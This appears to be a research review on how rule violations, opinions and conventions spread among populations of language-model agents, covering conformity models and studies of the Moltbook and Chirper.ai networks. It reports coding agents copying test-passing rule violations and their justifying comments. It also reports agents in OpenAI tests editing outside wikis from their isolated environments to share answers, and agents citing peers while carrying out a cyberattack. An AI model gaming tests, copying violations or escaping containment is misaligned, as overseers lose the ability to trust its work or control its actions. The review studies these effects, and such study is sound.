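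GPT-5.5's low rates rose when its agents could try again. When an agent's first attempt failed, Hu and colleagues returned the test results and let it revise its code for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5 then adopted the approach in 14.5% of these cases after three examples and in 24.9% after ten. But with a shared memory of earlier submissions and results, GPT-5.5 never adopted the approach over 12 rounds of new tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 adopted it in 28.7% of submissions.

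### When copying grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare violation becomes more common as agents pass work along. Suppose that a small share x of the passing submissions are violations, and that each agent sees k of these submissions before it writes its own. The chance of seeing a violation is about kx, and an agent that sees one commits its own with probability θ₁. An agent that sees none passes without a violation with probability u₀. Among the passing submissions that reach the next agent, the share of violations is then about kθ₁x / u₀. Each handover therefore multiplies x by

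R = kθ₁ / u₀

When violations are rare, they spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.63 if agents pass honestly 80% of the time and 1.25 if they do so 40% of the time. Harder tasks can therefore cause violations to spread when they would otherwise die out, even if agents are no more willing to copy, because there are fewer honest submissions to dilute the violations.

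The researchers tested this in chains of six agents. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, they estimated R at 3.4 when the violating code included comments justifying it, and below 1 when it did not. These comments became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain, and violations spread. Adding enough correct solutions to the pool reversed the growth. Under the formula, the turning point was where added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates in the pool. Violations persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%.

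Vaid's task is an extreme case because no honest solution can pass the visible tests, so only violations are labeled as accepted. Copying may be much less common in ordinary work, where honest code usually passes. In another of Hu and colleagues' tests, an agent combined several other agents' submissions into a final version. Almost no violations remained in that version if one of the ordinary agents had also passed the check.

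Code review also slowed the spread. Asking agents to inspect their own code reduced violations for every model tested. Separate reviewer agents blocked most of the violations they reviewed but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more violations through when they knew the code had passed the automated check, so a pass can mislead both reviewers and the agents that copy the code.

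### Other rules and unplanted violations

All three studies used programming tasks, and most of their experiments began with a violation or message that the researchers had supplied. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) instead tested compliance with an environmental regulation. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants, and suppliers that met the regulation cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the penalty was weak, news that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models. The agents learned what had happened to the peer but had no work to copy, and their choices did not feed back to anyone, so the experiment concerns permission and deterrence more than the spread of violations.

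Violations can also arise and spread without researchers planting them. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real cyberattack by OpenAI agents, some of which cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that these agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat before they encountered the others.

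## Whether imitation holds in very large populations

Results for large populations seem to conflict partly because researchers have asked different questions. For example, a large group may never agree completely but still keep an overwhelming majority. It helps to ask separately whether a large group still agrees, whether chance or the models' own bias determines what it agrees on, and how long a wrong majority lasts. The answers also depend on how much of the population each agent sees.

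### The critical group size

The best-known limit comes from the experiment in which agents choose between two arbitrary opinions after reading a list of everyone else's. In an early version of the study, *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly agents follow the majority, called the majority force β, in groups of 10 to 1,000. Once the list was long enough, β fell as the list grew. They therefore estimated a critical group size for each model, above which a group no longer agrees within a reasonable time.

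The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Its published critical group sizes are about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. All these models are now old, and the evidence for the largest groups is thin. In the early version of the study, the average time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents came from a single run.

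Agreement in this study means unanimity, which becomes harder in larger groups even if β stays the same. Suppose that agents have no lean and nearly all of them hold A. The steady state, m = tanh(βm), is then close to 1. For large x, tanh(x) is about 1 − 2e^(−2x), so m is about 1 − 2e^(−2β). The share of agents holding B is (1 − m)/2, or e^(−2β), and the expected number of dissenters in a group of N is

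N·e^(−2β)

The dissenters are not a fixed minority. Agents have no memory, so one that strays to B usually returns to A at its next turn, while others stray. The group is unanimous whenever the number of dissenters happens to be zero. If agents stray independently and the expected number is 1, this is the case about 37% of the time, so the group soon becomes unanimous. If the expected number is 20, it is the case about twice in a billion. Setting the expected number to 1 gives the threshold

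β = (ln N) / 2

The threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80, 3.5 for 1,000 and 6.9 for a million. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same formula by working out when ordinary random variation is large enough to bring a group to unanimity. The expected time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N when β is above the threshold, but exponentially with N when β is below it, because unanimity then requires a rare fluctuation.

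The fitted curve does not predict that large groups split into lasting factions. If β is between 1 and the threshold, a large group has one big majority and a few stray dissenters. If β is below 1, the agents keep switching, so the group forms neither a lasting majority nor factions. A university press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, instead describes groups above the critical size as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision.

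The team compares its critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate, usually 150 to 200, of how many social relationships a person can maintain. But maintaining relationships is very different from choosing between two letters, and the team did not test people on the letter task.

### Why the majority force fell

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that β fell because models have trouble reading long lists. A majority of 600 to 400 has the same ratio as one of 60 to 40, so an agent that read both lists perfectly should respond the same way to each. Itkin gave six models the original prompt with lists of different lengths. The models always followed a majority of 75% to 25%, even in the longest lists. But GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B responded less and less to narrow majorities as the lists grew.

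Itkin then added the exact tally to the prompt, and GPT-4o's β stopped falling. The β of DeepSeek's chat model stayed at about 1.9 with or without the tally. Two newer reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed even narrow majorities in long lists without a tally.

The experiment shows that a tally removes the limit for GPT-4o, but it does not show that the model misreads long lists. In a control, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its performance did not decline as the lists grew. Itkin treats this as support for the reading explanation. But if a model can identify the majority in a long list when asked, something other than misreading must weaken its response when it chooses an opinion.

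De Marzo and colleagues found similar evidence when they asked ten models for the more frequent letter in lists where neither letter made up more than 60%. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, and longer lists did not consistently lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore count as well as GPT-4o, although it hardly follows majorities when asked for an opinion. If GPT-4o's counting errors follow the same S-shaped curve as its opinions, an accuracy of 76% corresponds to a β of about 6.5, well above the 3.1 required for unanimity among 501 agents.

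The older models seem able to identify the majority when asked to, but make less use of it when asked to choose an opinion to support. A tally would help whether the models have trouble reading the list or using it. Many real systems display counts of downloads, votes or likes, so the critical size is poor protection against cascades.

### Unanimity and lasting majorities

Itkin's finding that some models have no critical size also depends on a different test of agreement. Itkin tests whether β stays above 1, the condition for a large group with no lean to keep any majority. By this test, the limit is about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, though Itkin does not claim these figures are exact. The early version of De Marzo's study used the same test and put the limit at about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. These limits fell to 30 and 80 when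 the team required unanimity.

The two tests can give very different results, as they do for DeepSeek, whose β is 1.9. At that value, only groups of up to e^3.8, or about 45 agents, can easily reach unanimity. A group of 1,000 would need a β of about 3.5. Yet the steady state for β = 1.9 is m = 0.947, so about 97% of the 1,000 agents would hold the same opinion and about 27 would dissent. The percentage would be the same for a million such agents, though they would practically never be unanimous.

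How much unanimity matters depends on what the agents are doing. If 97% of trading agents sell at the same moment, they harm the market about as much as if all of them did. Unanimity matters more when a single dissenter can stop something, for instance by reporting a violation.

An existing majority may survive a fall in β below 1. Itkin's limits depend on how agents respond to narrow majorities, and even the models with a limit always followed a majority of 75%. A very large group of such agents might never move away from an even split, but it would stay unanimous if it started that way. A single S-shaped curve cannot describe both responses, so a critical size estimated from narrow majorities applies only to whether a majority forms.

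### Newer models and longer lists

The decline in β may not apply to newer models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), the team's follow-up with meaningful opinions, measured the response curve for groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini on three pairs of opinions. As groups grew, β held steady or rose slightly, while the lean h tended to shrink. The team suggests that a longer list takes up more of the context and so weakens the model's own opinion.

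Both changes make it easier for a majority to override the agents' lean. With β = 2, a group can get stuck only if the lean is below about 0.27. If the lean were 0.3 in a group of 50 but 0.2 in a group of 500, only the larger group could get stuck. Results from groups of 50 may therefore understate the risk in larger ones.

The two studies used different models and different prompts. The first described the other agents as friends and used meaningless letters as opinions, while the follow-up described them as AI agents and used political positions, so it is unclear whether better models or different prompts explain the change. Running the original prompt on current models, with up to 1,000 agents, would be a cheap way to find out. Even a steady β would not make large groups unanimous, because the threshold rises with N.

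### Chance and the models' lean

If a group starts evenly split, its size determines how much chance matters. A lean pushes every group the same way, while random replies push different groups in different directions, and their effect on m shrinks as 1/√N. For β above 1 and a small lean h towards A, a linear approximation to the response curve gives the probability that the group settles on B:

Φ(−βh√N / √(β − 1))

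Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With β = 2 and a lean of 0.01, an agent that sees an even split chooses its favoured option 51% of the time, a preference that would take thousands of trials to detect. A group of 50 agents would settle against this lean about 44% of the time, compared with 26% for 1,000 agents and 2% for 10,000. A bias so hard to detect in one agent can therefore decide the outcome in a large group.

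Larger groups were likewise more predictable when agents met in pairs, as Flint and colleagues found.

When agents join a population one at a time, as in the song experiment, chance still affects the outcome however large the population grows, because the later agents arrive after the early random events. If a group starts on the wrong side of its tipping point, random variation might carry a small group back across, but a large one will almost certainly move to the wrong majority.

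### How long a wrong majority lasts

The averaging that makes large groups predictable can also keep them stuck. With β = 2 again, and a lean of 0.1 towards A, a group that has settled on B has a steady state at m = −0.93, where between 3% and 4% of agents hold A. The group escapes if chance carries it to the tipping point at m = −0.20, where 40% hold A. That takes a net gain of about 18 agents in a group of 50 and about 364 in a group of 1,000.

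At every step of the way, the next change is more likely to be a loss for A than a gain. The next reply adds a supporter of A if the program picks an agent that holds B and the agent answers A. The probability of this is

R = (1 − m)/2 × P(m)

The reply removes a supporter if the program picks an agent that holds A and the agent answers B, which has probability

L = (1 + m)/2 × (1 − P(m))

At m = −0.6, for instance, R/L is 0.54, so a gain is only about half as likely as a loss. The chance of reaching the tipping point is roughly the product of these ratios, with one factor for each agent the group must gain. Doubling the group doubles the number of factors and so roughly squares the product. The expected waiting time, which is roughly the inverse of that chance, therefore grows as e^(cN). The constant c depends only on β and h:

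c = ∫ [artanh(m) − β(m + h)] dm

The integral runs from the steady state to the tipping point. In this example, c is about 0.16. Working through all the steps for a group of 50 gives an expected wait of about 55,000 rounds, if each agent replies once per round on average. For 100 agents, it is more than 100 million rounds.

The constant c is much smaller if the lean is almost strong enough to rule out a contrary majority. With β = 2 and a lean of 0.25, c is about 0.005. Random variation would then end a contrary majority within tens of rounds in a group of 50, but the majority could last practically for ever in a group of 10,000. A test on a small group could therefore miss a wrong majority that would be extremely stable in a large deployment.

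Experiments support the boundary this theory relies on. For each of nine models, De Marzo and colleagues chose 20 pairs of opinions at random and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents on the less favoured side. That majority persisted for pairs below the boundary, while groups returned to the favoured side for pairs above it. The outcome also depended on the size of the starting majority. When 70% of Gemma 3 27B agents started with the option they favoured less, "biological sex classification", some groups kept it and others switched. When 90% started with it, nearly all groups kept it. No experiment can run for 100 million rounds, so how long such majorities last in larger groups remains a prediction.

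Those predictions assume that β and h never change and that agents' random replies are independent. In practice, a shared shock would usually end a wrong majority first. A new version of the model could change every agent's lean at once, or all the agents might read the same news. Shared shocks don't average out in a large population, so they can end a wrong majority among a million agents as easily as among 50. They can also push a large group into a wrong majority that it would never have reached by chance.

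Memory could make wrong majorities last longer by making agents slower to change their attitudes. Itkin found that in a single interaction, DeepSeek moved its attitude about 27% of the way towards its partner's when the prompt included a history of earlier interactions, compared with 41.5% in a separate estimate without that history. Itkin did not test the effect on wrong majorities.

### When no agent sees everyone

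So far, every agent has seen the whole group. In a population of millions, that would mean reading millions of lines before each reply, so an agent is more likely to see a total, a sample, a ranked feed or posts from a few contacts.

A large majority can last even if each agent sees only a small random sample of opinions. Assume that agents have no lean, β is 2 regardless of list length, and each agent sees a fresh sample before it replies. With a sample of one opinion, replies average m·tanh(β), which is closer to an even split than m, so no majority can last in a large population. With a sample of three, the steady state is m = 0.90, a majority of 95%. If each agent saw every opinion, the majority would rise only to 98%.

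When agents read samples instead of long lists, any difficulty with long lists no longer limits the size of the population. A wrong majority's expected lifetime still grows exponentially with the total number of agents, because every agent samples from the whole population and no group is isolated from the majority.

A ranked feed is also a global view, but it over-represents popular opinions. If a site lists the most popular posts first, an opinion with 60% support might fill the first page, and agents would respond as though everyone held it. The ranking could then turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. It also makes manipulation easier, since changing the top posts changes what every agent sees.

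If each agent instead sees only its own community, the size of the community replaces N in the formulas. For example, if a million agents are divided into 20,000 separate communities of 50, with β = 2 and a lean of 0.1, and every community starts evenly split, about 7.5% of the communities, or 1,500, will settle against the lean by chance. A single population of a million that starts evenly split would practically never do so.

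But if all 20,000 communities start with a wrong majority, about one will escape every three rounds at first, since each takes 55,000 rounds on average to escape. A wrong majority in one population of a million would outlast any experiment. Dividing the population therefore makes local mistakes more common, but a mistake shared by everyone doesn't last as long. Real communities overlap, however, and agents that belong to several would bring the population closer to the global case.

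When agents in a network see only their neighbours, a wrong majority can end without the whole population reaching a tipping point. If a cluster of agents switches by chance and its members mostly see one another, the cluster can sustain itself and grow at its edges. Physicists call this process nucleation in magnets. The size at which a cluster starts to grow doesn't depend on the size of the population, and a larger population has more places where one can form. A wrong majority could therefore end sooner in a larger network, the opposite of what happens when everyone sees everyone.

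A minority opinion's survival in a cluster depends on neighbours having many neighbours in common. If links run at random across the population, members of a cluster mostly see outsiders, and the network behaves more as if every agent could see the whole population. The links may also change over time. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents decide whether to contact an existing connection or someone new. If they mostly keep contacts who agree with them, they could form clusters where a minority opinion survives.

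Experiments suggest that an opinion's influence among agents depends on its content as well as on how many agents hold it. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 separate communities, rather than one population of that size, in which agents repeatedly exchanged messages and revised their opinions. A model in which agents tend to reduce social pressure predicted how individual opinions changed, including in networks with structures it had not been fitted to. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer influenced others the most, and communication made the communities more accurate. On political statements, communication often moved opinions to the right.

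The estimates of escape times use a curve that gives every opinion the same weight. If correct answers influence agents more than wrong ones, as Zou found, then on questions they can check, agents should escape a wrong majority more easily than those estimates suggest. Political opinions and arbitrary conventions have no such correction.

### Herding among a million agents

Researchers simulated very large populations before most of these measurements existed. OASIS, a 2024 simulation based on X and Reddit, could run up to a million agents and included a test of herding. Its models are now outdated, but its two kinds of feed are still useful to compare. One showed everyone the same ranking of popular posts, as on Reddit, and the other selected posts to match each agent's interests.

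Itkin later reconstructed both kinds of feed, replacing the language models with simple rules fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. In the herding test, which used the shared ranking, the result approached the prediction based on the average agent's response as the population grew. With the interest feed, Itkin divided the population into communities and measured polarisation. A gap between the prediction and the result remained however many agents there were. It shrank only as the number of communities grew, in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

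The gap remained even though the agents were not especially easy to influence. Itkin's rule, fitted to 800 decisions, gave an agent's earlier view a weight of 1.17 and the feed a weight of 0.60. Agents in the same community still drifted in the same direction because they saw the same posts, so their deviations did not cancel.

Itkin found the same contrast in a simulated economy, where agents chose how much to work and spend. The contrast held for 12 of 13 combinations of model and prompt, with models from five companies. GPT-4o mini was the exception, because a prediction that accounted for the communities did not improve enough on the simple average.

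These tests measure how well an average agent predicts the population, not how long a wrong majority lasts. A close prediction under a shared ranking doesn't mean that herding is weak, since the average agent may follow the ranking closely. But the tests do show why a count of agents can be misleading, because a million agents are all exposed to the same mistake if they read one ranking, but not if they are in separate communities.

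## Evidence from social networks run for AI agents

On two social networks, Moltbook and Chirper.ai, researchers can observe large populations of agents reading and answering one another's posts for months, without an experimenter setting the questions. Studies of the two sites differ on whether the agents influence one another, partly because the records contain what agents wrote but seldom what they had read.

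### How the two platforms work

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and vote them up or down, and the feed can rank posts by score. People are only supposed to watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, but far fewer ever wrote anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 active agents up to early October, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

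The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a scheduler wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, and the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it. It checks the feed and may comment or post. Its context then contains its owner's instructions, the platform's checklist and other agents' posts. Researchers disagree about how much the agent remembers from earlier visits.

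Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents that resembles X, opened in April 2023 (*Are you in a Masquerade?*, 2023). A person writes a short description of a character, and the platform runs that character as an agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents over about a year. Each agent has a memory of its own posts and actions. At each turn it picks an action from a list, such as posting, replying, following another agent or looking up trending posts.

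### Popular posts and votes

De Marzo and colleagues found that most posts on Moltbook get few comments and a handful get thousands, much as on Reddit. They suggest that agents follow majorities and prefer popular content. But attention can be unequal without imitation, because some posts may appeal to most agents. In the song experiment, recommendations were already quite unequal among agents that saw no counts.

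Upvotes also rise more slowly than comments. A post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. The cause is unknown. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including hidden disapproval, since downvotes make up only 0.31% of votes.

Popular posts may not be the main way agents find one another. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined the first comment each agent made on another's post during the site's first two weeks. In 85.9% of cases, the post was new and had fewer than ten upvotes. Spam accounts that targeted such posts may have inflated this figure, but it suggests that agents often respond to posts before many others have upvoted them.

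Votes could also change what an agent does next. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and report that the agents posted more after a success. Among agents with the most karma, a running total of approval, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted post, compared with about 35% among agents with little karma.

These shares need a baseline. If an agent's most upvoted post falls at a random point among its n posts, the expected share after it is

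(n − 1) / (2n)

The share expected by chance is 33% for three posts, 43% for seven and just under 50% for a very long series. The low shares among agents that post little are therefore about what chance would produce. Only the excess above 50% among the most popular agents needs explaining, and the launch could explain it, since more agents were around to vote in the early weeks.

Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of 9,214 agents moved away from their stated personas after their most upvoted post. But agents drifted during their first week on the site too, without any selection for upvotes. In addition, a craze for minting tokens produced 57% of all posts in the dataset, each with a fixed piece of code. An agent that joined the craze after its most upvoted post would appear to have drifted, even if the votes had no effect on it.

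A study with a better control found no evidence that agents responded to votes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten. They tested whether the next ten posts moved towards the highest-scoring posts in a group and away from the lowest-scoring, then repeated the test with the scores shuffled within each group. The real scores predicted the agents' later posts no better than the shuffled ones. The test may miss weak effects, because many posts receive no votes and posts within a group can have tied scores.

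### Whether communities grow alike

Agents on Moltbook rarely hold a conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. A classifier detected no argumentative link between the comment and the post in 64.6% of cases. But an agent can copy a post without answering it, so a lack of conversation does not rule out imitation.

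*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested for influence more directly. When an agent commented on a post, the researchers compared that post with the agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20. The agent's posts moved no closer to it than to a random post from the same day. This is good evidence against lasting influence from a single post, but weaker evidence against brief influence, because an agent could copy a post while it is in context and no longer have it there at its next visit.

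The same study found no narrowing of content across the platform. After the first few days, the average content of a day's posts barely changed, and individual posts remained about as different from one another as before. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, report that communities develop norms. They grouped similar posts in 189 submolts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear convention. The model found at least one convention in 69% of the submolts. Recurring patterns could come from imitation, but also from common instructions or the topic. The token posts were an extreme case of a shared template.

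Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 submolts for 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight, while the platform as a whole became more varied. Long-standing members of the 12 submolts showed no significant convergence, although they should have converged most if agents gradually adapted to their communities. Newcomers' first posts were already closer to their chosen submolt than to a random one, with an average similarity of 0.47 against 0.34. Agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4.

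The researchers conclude that communities attract similar agents instead of changing them. That explains the lack of gradual change, but a newcomer may have read the submolt just before writing its first post and copied it immediately, which would look the same as arriving already similar. Agents' profile descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in the similarity of first posts, which is consistent with either explanation. The owners' full instructions might help decide between them, but they are not public.

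Comments on Moltbook are more varied than those a single model produces, but less varied than those humans write. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found this order on every topic when it compared the first 15 comments on each Moltbook post with human Reddit threads and with a simulation in which one model played different personas. Moltbook's mix of models and owners may add variety, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of agents reading one another.

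### A year of connections on Chirper.ai

The evidence for gradual influence is stronger on Chirper.ai. Hashemi and Macy found that agents tended to follow similar agents from the start, and that the similarity between connected agents then rose about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that had no character description, so shared descriptions cannot explain the rise.

Changes across the whole platform could explain it, though. Over the same period, posts became easier for a detector to identify as AI text, which suggests that agents' writing was changing generally. The platform also used several language models, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), and any change to them could affect many agents at once. Pairs of agents that never connected would be a useful comparison, because if they became more alike at the same rate,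 the connections had no effect.

The political results are similarly ambiguous. Hashemi and Macy identified 1,988 agents with a clear leaning and enough political posts, and 1,678 of them leaned liberal. Language models often lean liberal without any interaction, so this majority may not result from imitation. The network scored 0.78 on a measure of polarisation, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for human networks, but its agents were less likely than people to connect mainly with their own side.

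In Hashemi and Macy's study, adding neighbours' posts and opinions to an agent's description raised the F1 score for predictions of its leaning, a measure of their accuracy, from 64 to 69 out of 100. Since similar agents already tend to follow one another, information about neighbours would improve predictions even if neighbours had no influence. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, not causal.

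### Counting cascades

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, measured cascades on Moltbook. They searched three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated the first post with a phrase as the start of a cascade and later posts with it as adoptions, which gave 10,323 cascades. Cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, which means that about one in 37 cascades that reach a given size also reach ten times that size.

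A few enormous cascades could expose much of the population to the same content. But two agents can easily write the same two-word phrase independently, and some phrases are far more common than others in any large body of text, so the distribution of cascade sizes is weak evidence of copying. The method also misses agents that adopt an idea in their own words.

Yee and Koh also estimated the effect of repeated exposure, using two models whose results seem to conflict. In the first, the probability of adopting a phrase rises from 0.8% with no exposures to about 9% after ten and levels off near 22 exposures. In the second, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption among agents that have not yet adopted the phrase. Selection could explain the second result, because agents inclined to use a phrase adopt it early, leaving those least likely to adopt it. Neither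 model can establish that exposure caused adoption, because there is no record of what each agent read.

### A wiki that preserved what agents could see

A better record comes from several small German wikis that were not designed for agents. In May and June 2026, agents taking timed tests run by OpenAI discovered that they could edit these wikis from inside their isolated test environments, and used them to pass one another questions and answers. The wikis stored every version of each page and a list of recent edits, so De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could reconstruct what was available to each agent before it wrote.

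The study covered 1,201 usernames, roughly one per agent. When an agent added to an existing page, its probability of choosing a given page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits. Agents also built their usernames from pieces of recent ones, such as "Scout" or "Helper". For 17 conventions with two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test, an agent's first choice closely matched the shares of each form already on the page. When one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent edits elsewhere, agents used the page's more common form 72% of the time.

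If ρ is the share of form A on the page, an agent chooses A with probability

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

Here μA is the probability of writing A when only B is in view, and μB is the probability of writing B when only A is in view. If both were zero, an agent would choose A as often as A appears. An early majority would then neither grow nor shrink on average, whereas steep response curves turn a small majority into a large one.

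When μA and μB are above zero, these habits slowly pull a page towards the share μA / (μA + μB). The effect of an early imbalance shrinks in proportion to n^−(μA + μB), where n is the number of uses on the page. The sum μA + μB averages 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typography. As a page grows from 10 uses to 1,000, about 66% of an early imbalance would remain for a coined term, but only 28% for typography. Agents can therefore preserve a chance imbalance for a long time without amplifying it, especially when training has given them no habit to return to.

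The wiki gives better evidence of imitation than the social networks do, because different agents could see different text and tended to write text similar to what they saw. Such immediate copying could also explain why newcomers to a submolt seem to fit in at once. But the wiki agents were not assigned to pages at random. Agents on the same page often had the same task, which could have led them to similar choices. The record also shows only which text was available to them, so we don't know whether they read it.

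### Human operators and common instructions

On Moltbook, some of the apparent imitation may come from people. One owner can run many accounts, and the 1.5 million agents registered early on belonged to about 17,000 people, as De Marzo and colleagues note. *The Moltbook Illusion* describes a security flaw that let people post directly as any agent.

Li tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and prompts from a person should make those intervals less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

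These shares are rough, because an autonomous agent can also post irregularly if it often decides to write nothing. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours afterward. But the paper attributes a later rise in regular posters to agents that needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the claim that owners had to reconnect their agents.

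Li also traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, but agents may still have spread them. On average, 91% of this content appeared in new posts rather than replies, which Li interprets as broadcasting by people. However, agents that read about a theme in the feed and then wrote their own posts about it would produce the same pattern.

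Shared instructions can look like imitation, as one of the six themes shows. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. Moltbook's own instruction file suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with, so thousands of agents could have picked up the phrase from the file without reading one another's posts.

Changes to such files can also affect the whole population at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes in 40 days. New limits on posting took effect immediately, while agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist after 1 March halved the number of daily posts. Researchers who compare agents before and after such a change could easily mistake the effect of the new instructions for social influence.

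### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate imitation from these other causes, researchers need to control what agents read. They could save an agent's state when it wakes, including its model, instructions and memory, and run four copies from that point. The first copy would see the real feed, and the second would see the same posts without votes or ranking. The third would see human-written posts on the same topics. The fourth would see no posts and provide the independent baseline.

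All the copies would have the same model, owner and interests, and people could not intervene during the trial. Over many agents and repeated runs, the difference between the first two copies would measure the effect of votes and ranking. The difference between the second and third would measure how much agents respond specifically to other agents' writing, provided the human posts were similar in length and style.

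This would measure herding. To test whether herding grows into a cascade, researchers would need to copy an entire submolt into several parallel worlds, as in the Music Lab experiment, and check whether these worlds diverge more than copies in which agents cannot see one another's new posts.

Moltbook could run a simpler test on the live site by giving randomly chosen new posts an extra upvote and recording which agents saw them. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a human platform where one such vote made further upvotes 32% more likely. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be humans or bots, then tracked the recipients' later behaviour and its spread to others. To test whether rewards change agents' behaviour on Moltbook, researchers should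 assign the rewards by owner, because dozens of accounts may share one person's instructions.
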